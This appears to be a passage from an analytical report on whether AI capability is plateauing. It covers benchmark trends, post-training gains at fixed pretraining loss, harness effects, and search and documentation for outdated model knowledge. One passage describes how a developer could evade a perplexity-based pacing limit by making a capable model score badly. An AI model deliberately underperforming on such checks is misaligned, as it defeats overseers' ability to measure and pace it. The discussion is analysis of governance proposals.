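| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 6 |

The reception of GPT-5 in August 2025 prompted much of the talk of a plateau. In the ten months after its release, the record score rose at a rate of about 15 points a year, slightly above the trend.

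The last column also shows that short spans are poor evidence. Claude Fable 5's score could plausibly be anywhere from 159 to 166, a margin on either side about as large as three months of normal growth. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both released in July, scored about a point lower, which is too small a difference to show whether growth has stalled or continued. Even a much longer pause would not settle the question. Epoch AI notes that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, longer than any model since, and the fastest growth in the table followed that year.

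*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November, scored 5 points above GPT-6 Astra on the firm's Intelligence Index. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15 percent of the cost per task. On the firm's index for coding agents, though, GPT-6.2 Astra scored no higher than GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 3 points below its predecessor, mostly because it more often left key facts out of its answers to questions about code.

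#### One speed-up or two

The trend in loss has bent recently and the trend in ability has not, so the question is what made ability accelerate earlier and whether that can continue. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist broke the ECI down by company and found that only OpenAI's models accelerated in 2024. Anthropic's did not accelerate until late 2025, when their pace of improvement also roughly doubled. The frontier as a whole therefore sped up only once, because OpenAI set the pace first and Anthropic set it later. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning caused both accelerations and that Anthropic began using it later.

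That reading suggests that the present rate of improvement comes from one successful method. Progress might then halt if that method ran out before another replaced it, though the reading gives no sign that this is happening.

In an April 2026 report, Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and checked how well each curve predicted later scores. The ECI, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index had accelerated, while the fourth measure, built from a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML, rose in a straight line. In WeirdML, a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting developers have not trained for. The other three measures lean towards mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best, so Epoch warns that progress in other areas may not have sped up.

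The report is stronger evidence that growth sped up than that it didn't slow down. Six of the eight curves can only rise at a constant rate or get steeper, which is the opposite of the problem with Shukla's S-shaped curves, all of which had to flatten. The other two allow separate straight segments, so they could have shown growth slowing, but the one that fit better showed it speeding up.

### Time horizons

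METR's measure has units that are easier to interpret. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the longest time horizon of any public model as of November 2026 at up to 27 hours, on new and harder tasks whose answers can be checked. In March 2025 the longest was about an hour. The paper estimates that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year.

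METR originally estimated a doubling every seven months, or a little over threefold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on an earlier update, gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months for models released in 2024 and 2025. The new figure is almost the same, so the faster trend has continued through another year of models.

The 27-hour estimate is uncertain. METR (2026) warned in March that its results were growing more sensitive to analysis choices because models were solving most of its tasks. Correcting one modelling mistake cut recent models' estimated horizons by as much as 20 percent. The new tasks help, but it is still hard to estimate how long a skilled person would need to complete a task.

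In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to include the uncertainty in those human times. METR had averaged the successful human attempts and treated the result as exact. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and an error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. At the present pace, a factor of 2.3 equals just over four months of progress. The doubling time shifted by less than 10 percent in every version, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same number moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. METR may have given its harder tasks to faster people, which could still affect the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias.

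The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises by the same amount each time the human completion time doubles. It found that two-minute tasks were nearly as hard for the AI systems as thirty-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so some of the earlier growth in horizons may have required little improvement in capability. But the frontier had passed 30 minutes by March 2025, so this does not apply to the later rise from one hour to 27.

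### Critics of the benchmarks

METR measures time horizons on tasks it chose because they can be scored. In September and November 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that the tasks AI completes inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than one would expect from extrapolating benchmark results. Both companies have strong reasons to use their own models well, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain the gap.

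Naam's point is about the level of capability, which matters because a frozen model's value depends on the work it does, not on its test scores. Whether it also counts against the trend depends on how the ratio of real to measured horizons changes over time. Suppose that real horizons are a tenth of the measured ones. If that fraction stays constant, real work follows the benchmarks with a delay of 3.3 doublings, or about twelve months, and nothing has levelled off. If the fraction shrinks every year, progress on real work is slower than METR's trend, and could even have stopped while the benchmarks rose. Distinguishing these cases requires comparable measurements of the same kind of work at several dates.

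The gap may be widening, because reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the result, and this is possible far more often for benchmark tasks than for office work. However, Kinniment and colleagues find that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, though these tasks don't yield a clear doubling time.

The Stanford AI100 report of November 2026, the latest in a series of periodic assessments by academic experts, says that scaling is meeting limits. For pretraining, that judgement fits the small exponents of the scaling laws and OpenAI's three flat years, but it fits less well with OpenAI's loss in 2026. A limit on one method constrains ability only if no other method takes its place, and reinforcement learning took the place of pretraining from 2024 to 2025. The report is best read as a warning about how long the rise can last, since measured scores were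 still rising when it was published.

### What could still cause a plateau

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises the possibility that developers will run out of capital. That would slow progress rather than stop it, at least at first. If spending stayed flat, falling hardware prices would still let developers buy about 1.4 times as much compute each year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues assume. If algorithms also improved threefold a year, as in the estimates Forethought cites, effective compute would grow about 4.2-fold a year instead of twelvefold. A thousandfold gain would then take nearly five years instead of less than three.

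A real collapse in funding would be worse. A developer can immediately stop spending on training its next model, while serving its existing models brings in money. Such a collapse is probably the most natural route to the situation described in the plateau argument, in which existing models are widely available and nobody is paying for better ones.

Shortages of chips or electricity would have much the same effect as flat spending, because they limit how much compute developers can add, however much they can pay. Developers would also have to trade off serving existing models against training new ones, since both use much of the same hardware. If demand for today's models grew fast enough, it could delay their replacements.

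If the supply of text stopped growing, larger models could not reduce the part of the avoidable loss that Hoffmann's formula attributes to limited text. That part is about two-thirds of Chinchilla's avoidable loss with Hoffmann's original constants and about half with the corrected ones. Training on text written by other models and training on problems with checkable answers are two ways around this limit, but it is an open question how well they work outside mathematics and code.

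#### A plateau by agreement

Developers might also stop on purpose, and by late 2026 the heads of the leading companies were discussing this openly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for pacing frontier development. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures to propose a way to do it: developers would agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measures, and would not cross one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, linked the idea to the White House accord, under which the companies agreed to establish standards and best practices for safety. As Altman describes it, the accord does not commit them to a ceiling on capability.

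In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) examined a simple limit under which nobody trains a model with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They support it but think other ways of pacing would be better. One weakness is that a company could cheat by making a very capable model score badly. For example, a model that never outputs the letter Z would give zero probability to any token containing it, and its measured loss would be infinite because −ln 0 is infinite. An auditor would easily spot that trick but might miss a subtler one.

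The limit's larger weakness, which Pachocki acknowledges, is that it covers only pretraining. Larsen and colleagues think post-training alone could plausibly turn a current base model into a superhuman AI researcher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports a related worry at Anthropic that a cap would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Under a perplexity limit, pretraining loss could therefore stay flat while capability kept rising.

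Such a pause might also end abruptly. Unless the agreement restricted research as well as training, companies would keep discovering better algorithms that they weren't allowed to use at full scale. Larsen and colleagues expect that a company released from the limit, or willing to break it, could then catch up very quickly, perhaps to near the level it would have reached without the pause. Anyone who had relied on an existing model keeping its value would then face several generations of competition at once, after some years with little.

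## What still improves when the base model does not

If developers agreed to stop improving their base models, or could no longer afford to, they could still give the ones they had new post-training. Anyone could also build better software around a frozen model. How long existing models stay valuable therefore depends on what "existing model" means, and people use the phrase for at least three things:

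1. A frozen model in today's software, with nothing changed.
2. A frozen model in better software.
3. Today's base model with new post-training, which changes the weights but needs no new pretraining.

In the accounting office from the earlier example, model A will still draft letters in five years if nothing changes, but it won't reconcile the accounts. Better software might let it reconcile some of them, for instance by checking each page of entries before the model starts the next. If A's developer used new post-training to have the model practise on thousands of ledgers, the office might end up with something close to model B. A forecast of ten more years of value is modest if it covers only the unchanged product, but it hardly assumes a plateau if it allows new post-training, because measured ability could keep rising.

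### Almost three years of nearly flat loss

OpenAI's recent history is the closest thing to a test of how much models can improve without a better base model. Its pretraining loss hardly changed in the 33 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but its best ECI score rose by 29 points, or about 10.5 a year. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress in this period came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

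Models also became more useful. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* describes the model as better than any before it at carrying out complex real-world tasks from start to finish. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that claim, but the growth in METR's time horizons over the same years is consistent with it.

The experiment is imperfect because two base models with the same loss can still differ. OpenAI may have switched to a smaller base model trained on better text, and the change of tokenizer may hide some progress. So ability can clearly rise a lot while loss stays the same, but it is less certain that OpenAI could have achieved the same gains with GPT-4's own base model.

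Anthropic released figures in December that include some closer comparisons, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The scores below come from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The two companies measured loss on different text, so their losses are not comparable.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
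| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The identical losses of GPT-4o and o1 suggest but don't prove that they share a base model. o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 predicted text clearly better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. It had no reasoning training, so its score is little evidence of how well it could have done with the same training. The pattern continued between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, both released in 2026. Loss fell only from 0.250 to 0.248, while the score rose from 169.9 to 174.6.

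### How a model gains ability at the same loss

Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so it doesn't affect the pretraining loss. In rough outline, the developer of a reasoning model collects problems whose answers a program can check, such as equations or coding tasks with tests. The model writes many attempts at each problem, including its working. The program marks the attempts, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable. The model then tries again with the new weights.

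Suppose a base model can tackle a problem in two ways. It can answer at once, which is right 10 percent of the time, or work step by step and check the result, which is right 60 percent of the time. If it uses the second method in one attempt out of five, it succeeds 20 percent of the time overall. If training raises that share to 95 percent, it succeeds 57.5 percent of the time, although neither method has become more accurate.

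Longer reasoning can also improve an unchanged model's answers. A model does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, so a thousand tokens of working allow about a thousand times as much computation as a one-token answer. The working also stays in the context window, where later steps can use it. For example, a model that multiplies 47 by 36 without writing any steps has to produce 1,692 directly. If it first writes 47 × 30 = 1,410 and 47 × 6 = 282, it only has to add the two results.

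In practice, additional training and longer thinking come together. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* describes reasoning training as a series of stages that combine reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and let models think for longer. Epoch AI also found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in ability and faster growth. But heavier reinforcement learning, written reasoning and more computation per answer all arrived within a few months of one another, so nobody can say with much confidence how much each contributed.

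The base model still limits what this training can do, because the algorithm needs some successes to strengthen. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, a batch of 64 attempts has about a 6 percent chance of containing a success. If it solves the problem once in a million tries, the batch will almost never contain one. Easier practice problems and partial credit can help, but they can't supply everything pretraining left out.

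*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* compares base models with the best post-trained models of similar pretraining compute. The base models scored nearly as well on tests that depend heavily on knowledge, such as MMLU-Pro, but were much further behind in mathematics and in following instructions. At fixed pretraining compute, the best attainable scores stayed about the same over successive periods on four of six tests but kept rising in mathematics. New post-training for an old base model would therefore probably help an engineer more than someone who needs a model that knows more facts.

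### About half the speed

Vladimir Ivanov tried to put a number on progress at a fixed loss. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026) covers 19 open-weight reasoning models with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters, released from January 2025 to July 2026. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text from after the models' knowledge cutoffs, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and fitted the formula

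ECI = *a* + *b* × loss + *c* × release date

Newer models beat older ones whose base models predict text equally well (have the same loss) by 6.9 points a year, which is the estimate of *c*, with a 95 percent interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same era, so progress at fixed loss was 52 percent as fast, with an interval from 35 to 75 percent. Loss and release date together accounted for 90 percent of the variation in scores. At 6.9 points a year, a gain the size of the one from GPT-4o to o3 would take a little over three years.

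Ivanov got much the same result whether measuring loss on web pages, code or a mixture of other material, so OpenAI's use of code is less likely to have badly distorted its curve.

The 52 percent should not be read as a forecast, partly because Ivanov compared different base models with similar losses instead of retraining one base model repeatedly. Newer models also tend to have lower losses, so the effects of loss and date are hard to separate with only 19 models. Some changes to the analysis, such as using data from only one developer, can move the estimate considerably, though 52 percent stayed within the margin of error in every version Ivanov tried.

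The release date is also a proxy for everything else that improved during those 18 months, possibly including training on the outputs of stronger closed models. That training would stop helping once the closed models stopped improving. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to closed frontier models, especially if post-training were the only way developers could make progress. They might then put far more effort into it, which could speed up progress or exhaust the easy gains sooner.

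### More computation from the same weights

A strictly frozen model can't learn from any of this, but its users can have it use more computation on each answer. Some written reasoning makes a very large difference, as the running totals in Sinha and colleagues' experiment showed, but beyond that, more computation can add little. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking at its extra-high setting solved 52.9 percent at $1.90 per task. GPT-5.2 Pro, which uses more computation per answer, solved 54.2 percent at $15.72 per task, a gain of 1.3 points for more than eight times the cost.

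Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that most of the recent gains probably did not come from spending more computation on each task. If that's right, an older model could not have kept up with its successors just by thinking for longer.

Repeated attempts are much more useful when there is a way to tell good ones from bad ones. A model with 99 percent accuracy per step gets the office's 200-step accounts right about 13 percent of the time. If the accounting software could detect any error once the job was done, the model could start over until it succeeded, which would take seven or eight attempts on average. If the software instead checked the work every 20 steps, each stretch would have an 82 percent chance of being right, and the model would only have to redo the stretches that failed. The same model would then finish the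 whole job with about 22 percent more work than a single attempt.

Real checks are less reliable. Comparing records with the bank statement would reveal a missing payment, but not one filed under the wrong expense. If the model misunderstands how a supplier writes its invoices, it may also make the same mistake on every attempt. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), which ran five models in four configurable sets of surrounding software, found that repairs succeeded when the software returned a usable signal. Models often missed real errors when they checked their final work against criteria they had made up.

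*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which tested three open-weight models on 642 coding tasks, gives an idea of how much checking helps in programming. Runs in which the model ran the tests after its last edit had roughly double the odds of success, equivalent to raising a 50 percent chance to 67 percent. The comparison adjusts for the programming language, the software and the length of the run, but models may still test more often when a task is going well. Failed runs typically contained 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens as successful ones, so the models that failed had usually not given up early.

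### The same model in different software

The software around an agent, called a harness or scaffold, supplies the instructions and tools, manages the context window and decides when the model stops. For older models, a better harness could raise scores almost as much as a better model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, lists scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on software-engineering tasks that range from 33.6 percent in one harness to 53.6 percent in another, a difference of 20 points. Replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4 inside a single harness raised the score by about 24 points, from 49.0 to 73.2 percent.

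The same survey gives a range of only 73.2 to 77.6 percent for Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, and some of that difference may come from mixing two models. Stronger models may need less help. Figures from the software company Ramp, which micjm (2026) analyses in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, offer some support. GPT-6 Luna's score on coding tasks fell from 52.4 to 42.6 percent when Ramp moved the model from its own harness to a generic one, while Claude Fable 5.2 lost only 0.4 points. But GPT-6.1 Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder lost 0.8, although the two are about equally capable on the index micjm uses.

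Some strong models also remain sensitive to their software:

- Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro in a standardized harness and 55.4 percent in Anthropic's own, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026).
- Claude Opus 4.8 passed 92.3 percent of long multilingual office tasks in Anthropic's harness and 69.8 percent in OpenAI's, in *PolyWorkBench* (2026). The open-weight GLM-5.1 varied by less than one point in the same test.
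- GLM-5.3 varied by 13.5 points in how often it completed office tasks in full, in *Harness-Bench* (2026), which found no harness that was best for all ten models.

Experiments that isolate the harness have mostly found smaller effects. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on the same 80 private coding tasks, running each model in its maker's harness and in a neutral one. Claude scored 1.25 points lower in its maker's harness than in the neutral one, and GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher, but neither difference was distinguishable from zero. Claude's results varied by type of task. In its maker's harness, it scored 9 points lower on tasks from real code repositories and almost 24 points higher on programming-contest problems. Arjmandi divided the tasks this way only after seeing the results, so this difference needs another test.

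A Shandong University study ran five models through three harnesses on nearly 500 tasks. Dickson (2026) reports in *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* that the most elaborate and simplest harnesses had success rates within five points of each other, though the third did worse. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome about as often as rerunning the same one did.

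The results are similar outside programming. *ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026) ran 12 models in five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks. The harnesses' average success rates across the models ranged only from 42.9 to 45.2 percent.

Harnesses differ much more in cost. In the Shandong study, the same model's cost per task varied up to threefold, and *HarnessTax* (2026), from UC Berkeley and the company Arena, found differences of up to fivefold. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Golev, 2026) found that tokens per solved task differed up to 40-fold, while success rates differed by at most 8 points. A frozen model could therefore become much cheaper to use even if it never solved any new kinds of tasks.

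These differences are also between harnesses that already exist, so they don't show how much better software will add, and a firm that uses the best harness already has the gain. Small differences may have other causes. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found that the resources of the test computer alone could shift scores by more than the gap between leading models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that a new harness can change which tasks an agent solves without raising its total, which would be worse for an office that depends on the tasks the agent no longer solves.

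Better software around a model, called a harness, may mostly make good results more consistent. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three models on 36 long AI research tasks, with three tries at each. A model's best scores differed by at most 0.035 between harnesses, but its average scores varied more. Kimi K2.7-Code's average was 0.055 higher in its own harness than in Anthropic's. The average is the relevant score for a firm that can't tell which of three attempts is best.

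### Which gains would run out

The cause of the plateau would determine how long new post-training could continue. Post-training could continue if pretraining loss reached a limit, but a collapse in funding would probably end most of it, since reinforcement learning also takes computing power and skilled staff. Open-weight models are a partial exception, because other firms could keep training them if the original developer closed.

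The gains from further training may shrink even if developers can fund it. In the second half of 2025, a commenter on the forum post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggested that the recent speed-up came from reinforcement learning rapidly growing to the scale of pretraining. If that growth ended soon, the commenter reasoned, it would put progress less than a year ahead of the older trend. Judging by METR's figures for November 2026, the growth did not end soon, though better pretraining also contributed to the gains by then. The limit may vary by type of work. Developers can keep training where they can still write new problems with checkable answers, and 机器之心 reports that Anthropic already runs thousands of training environments of this kind. It also reports Kaplan's warning that intensive training on a badly designed reward can make a model's behaviour worse.

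Cost would limit how much computation a model could use per answer. If computation per dollar grew 1.4-fold each year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, the GPT-5.2 Pro result would take about six years to become as cheap as the GPT-5.2 Thinking result had been. Buyers would then get 1.3 more points on the puzzles for the old price. Cheaper computation would matter more for tasks that a model can attempt repeatedly and software can check.

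General-purpose harnesses seem closer to their limit, at least for the strongest models, because a very simple harness can often match an elaborate one. Software for particular jobs can still improve much more, because someone has to work out for each job what a correct result looks like and how a program could recognize it. Firms can do that without the model developer's help, and they could continue for years after the last new model.

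If model weights were frozen, developers could no longer train a model to work in a particular harness, so all the adapting would have to happen in the software. *Finding the Right Fit* cites an experiment in which such training added 22.6 points when a model worked in OpenAI's harness, but only 0.6 points when it worked in the harness its own maker had built.

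## Web search and context in place of newer training

Laws, prices and software keep changing after a frozen model's training data end, and extra computation cannot recover facts that the weights never contained. The model has to get them from web search or supplied documents.

Suppose a client asks the accounting office how much of a new van's price they can deduct this year. The limit changed in January, after the model's knowledge cutoff. The system has to get five steps right.

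| Step | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The model outputs a search query instead of an answer | It answers from memory with last year's limit |
| A search engine looks for matching pages | The query names a scheme that no longer exists, so it brings up old pages |
| The software adds the results to the context window | The results are out of date, or a careless website got the rule wrong |
| The model weighs the results against what it learned in training | It keeps the familiar old limit, or accepts a wrong page over a correct memory |
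| The model writes the answer | It quotes the new limit but calculates with the old one |

Models have difficulty deciding when to search, because the training data describe the old limit as the current one and nothing in the weights marks it as out of date. Developers try to get around this by placing rules in the context window before the user's question. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) extracted such rules from chatbots, including GPT-4.1 mini. They tell the model to search for news, prices, policies and software releases, and whenever a small mistake would have serious consequences. One set requires a search if the model is even "remotely uncertain" that its knowledge is current, which doesn't help when the model is certain but wrong.

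Searching every time would solve this problem, but it would cost more and would sometimes replace a correct answer from the model's memory with a wrong one from a web page. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) therefore tests both for failing to search when necessary and for searching unnecessarily. Half of its 400 questions depend on a fact from a November 2025 news article, and the other half are general questions on the same themes that can be answered without an article.

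### News questions with and without search

*FreshLLMs* (2023), an early test of search as a remedy for outdated training, put Google results into the prompt for 600 questions, some about fast-changing facts and some with false premises. The method beat earlier ways of adding search results. The number and order of the results affected how often the answers were right.

In February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues ran a much larger test on six commercial chatbots (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). Every day for two weeks, a program wrote 150 five-choice questions about that day's BBC News stories in six languages. With search turned on, Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6 percent right, Grok 4 95.0, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4 and GPT-5 85.0. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, got 69.0. In a comparison, turning search off lowered accuracy from 89–97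 percent to 51–61 percent.

Search clearly works for facts that are only hours old. But the models scored 51 to 61 percent without search, where random guessing would score 20 percent, so they could work out many answers from older knowledge or from the wording of the options. In a one-day follow-up without answer options, the best chatbots' accuracy was 11 to 13 percent lower, which would put them at roughly 80 percent.

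More than 70 percent of the errors occurred because the search returned a wrong source or no relevant source, and chatbots that found the right page almost always gave the right answer. This supports the plateau argument, since a search company can improve its index without changing the model's weights. It also means that a frozen model is only as current as the pages its search tool can find. Accuracy was 79 percent in Hindi, compared with 89 to 91 percent elsewhere, and the chatbots answering Hindi questions cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. A county's parking rules or a supplier's price list may also be harder to find than a BBC article.

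The chatbots did much worse when Suzgun and colleagues slightly altered a detail in the question, as a user with a poor memory might. Models that had scored 88 to 96 percent dropped to between 19 and 70 percent, and the most easily misled model accepted the false detail 64 percent of the time. The model that caught the most false details, 80 percent, ranked second in accuracy to one that caught 59 percent but was better at finding the right source. The false premises in this experiment came from the user, but a model with outdated knowledge can introduce its own, for example by searching for a recent statement by a minister who has since been replaced. Such searches would become more common the longer a freeze lasted.

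*LiveNewsBench* (2026) uses harder questions that require several searches and that nobody could answer from earlier knowledge. It leaves out facts that are still changing, such as the number of victims of a disaster. This makes scoring easier but removes a difficulty users often face.

The supply of good web pages may also deteriorate. Suzgun and colleagues cite an audit of 1,500 American newspapers which found that AI had written at least part of about 9 percent of new articles. During a plateau, the models writing such articles would have increasingly old knowledge, and some of their outdated assumptions could end up in pages that other models retrieve.

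### Where a model's knowledge really ends

Software could trigger a search for anything later than a model's stated cutoff, but a model's knowledge can become unreliable before then, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Dated Data* (2024), Jeffrey Cheng and colleagues compared how well models predicted successive versions of the same Wikipedia articles. They traced the mismatch between stated and actual cutoffs partly to recent web crawls, which contain many old copies of pages. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tests models on 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from five years and places the boundary of a model's knowledge where its accuracy drops.

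Developers have been narrowing the gap between a model's cutoff and its release. A speaker in Conffab's *Building SDKs in the Agentic Era* put the gap at six to twelve months, but it was no more than about three months for Claude Fable 5.1. A difference of a few months would hardly matter for a model still in use in 2031.

Models trained only on old books and newspapers give some idea of how knowledge ages over longer periods. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931 and measures how well it predicted nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. The model's error rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. If knowledge ages over decades like this, five years would do little damage to a model's general understanding of the world, although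 particular facts, like the limit on a tax deduction, can still change suddenly.

Other measurements are harder to interpret. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, has an error 42 percent higher on text from after its 2023 cutoff than on text from before it. For talkie, which has a 1930 cutoff, the figure is 41 percent. Llama can't have aged as much as talkie, so part of the gap between earlier and later text probably has another cause. For example, the models may have seen some of the earlier text during training.

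### Software that changed after training

Programming is a clearer test of whether a model uses the text it is given or what it learned in training, because code that relies on an outdated library often fails to run. Earlier models were poor at distinguishing library versions. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) cites a benchmark of 116 Python problems, each tied to a specific version of a library, on which GPT-4o solved 39.9 percent within ten attempts.

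*When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models use new information when they are given it. The researchers collected 270 changes made to popular Python libraries after December 2023 and asked 11 models to write a short program using each one. In a typical change, `scipy.histogram` was removed and programmers had to use `numpy.histogram` instead. When the models received only a brief description of the change, 75 percent of the programs used the new version and 43 percent of those ran, so only about a third of all the programs worked. Supplying the full documentation raised the share that ran from 43 to 66 percent, and asking the models to reason first or check their code afterwards added about 11 points.

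These were mostly small or old models, such as CodeLlama and GPT-4o mini. Stronger models do much better, provided they read the documentation. Vercel, the company behind the web framework Next.js, tested coding agents on features too new for their training data and reported the results in *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*. Without documentation, the agents passed 53 percent of the tests. With documentation they could choose to open, they still passed 53 percent, because in more than half of cases they never opened it. An explicit instruction to open it raised the figure to 79 percent. When Vercel instead kept a short index of the documentation permanently in the context window, with a line telling the agents to prefer the documents to their memory, the agents passed every test.

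That line did not always work. Next.js' *Improve agents-md prompt to force doc retrieval* describes a task in which the agent only had to log every request to a website. The new version of the framework handles this in `proxy.ts`, while older versions used `middleware.ts`. Agents told to prefer the documents failed every time, because the request sounded routine and they already had an answer. Agents told that they must read the documents succeeded in 20 to 40 percent of attempts, and those told that what they remembered about Next.js was wrong succeeded in all six. According to Next.js, version 16.3 of the framework automatically adds a notice with this warning to every project. The notice begins "This is NOT the Next.js you know".

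Next.js' *AI Agent Evaluations* showed in March 2026 how much the supplied documentation helped different models. Each of the 21 tasks is worth almost 5 percentage points.

| Model | Passed without documentation | Passed with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 86% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% | 86% |

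Google had a similar problem with its own software. *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills* (Schmid and McDonald, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro used Google's current programming kit in only 6.8 percent of 117 tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 28 percent. With a short guide and access to the documentation, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed at least 95 percent of the tasks in every category. Code passed if it avoided the retired kits, so it may have had other faults.

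The older Gemini 2.5 models gained much less from the same guide. How well a model uses a document depends on its weights, so models frozen in late 2026 should stay current more easily than models frozen two years earlier would have. By November, the strongest models were passing 97 to 100 percent of the tasks in Nuxt's *AI Agent Evaluations*, which cover another web framework, but those tasks do not separately test features newer than the models' training data.

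Somebody also has to keep the guides up to date. Schmid and McDonald warn that old ones could remain on users' computers and do more harm than good. Telling a model to trust a guide over its training is dangerous if the guide is older than the training data.

### From new facts to new skills

A model can learn about a changed file name from one line of context. Learning a language or an unfamiliar body of law from a document is much harder, because the model has to combine many new rules and apply them to cases the document doesn't mention.

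In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues built MTOB, a test of whether models can learn to translate a language from reference materials supplied in context. They gave models a grammar book, a word list and example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. The best model scored 44.7 when translating into English and 45.8 when translating from English, on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a reference translation. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that nearly all the benefit of the book came from its translated examples rather than its explanations of grammar. This is a weaker kind of learning than the test seemed to show, and it would not help with a subject that has rules but few worked examples.

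*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of material. Experts wrote 500 documents containing knowledge that models were very unlikely to have been trained on, such as the legal system of an invented country or the manual for a fictional fleet of delivery drones, and 1,899 tasks based on them. A model solved less than 1 percent of the tasks without the documents. Ten frontier models of the time solved an average of 17.2 percent when given the documents, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 percent.

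A solution counts only if it meets every criterion, and tasks have 16.6 criteria on average. By the formula for multi-step tasks, *p*^*n*, a model that met each of 17 criteria with probability 0.92 would pass only 24 percent of tasks. A model with a low score can therefore still give mostly right answers, though in many jobs somebody would have to finish them. In one task, a user asked for an urgent delivery and told the model to bypass the safety checks with a command that did not exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused, but the alternative it proposed left out the mandatory request for airspace clearance and did not specify which drone to send where.

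More than half of GPT-5.1's failed solutions ignored something in the document, more than 60 percent misapplied something, and many did both. Models did best when the document stated explicit rules and worst, averaging 11.8 percent, when they had to infer a law from experimental data or work inside a simulated environment.

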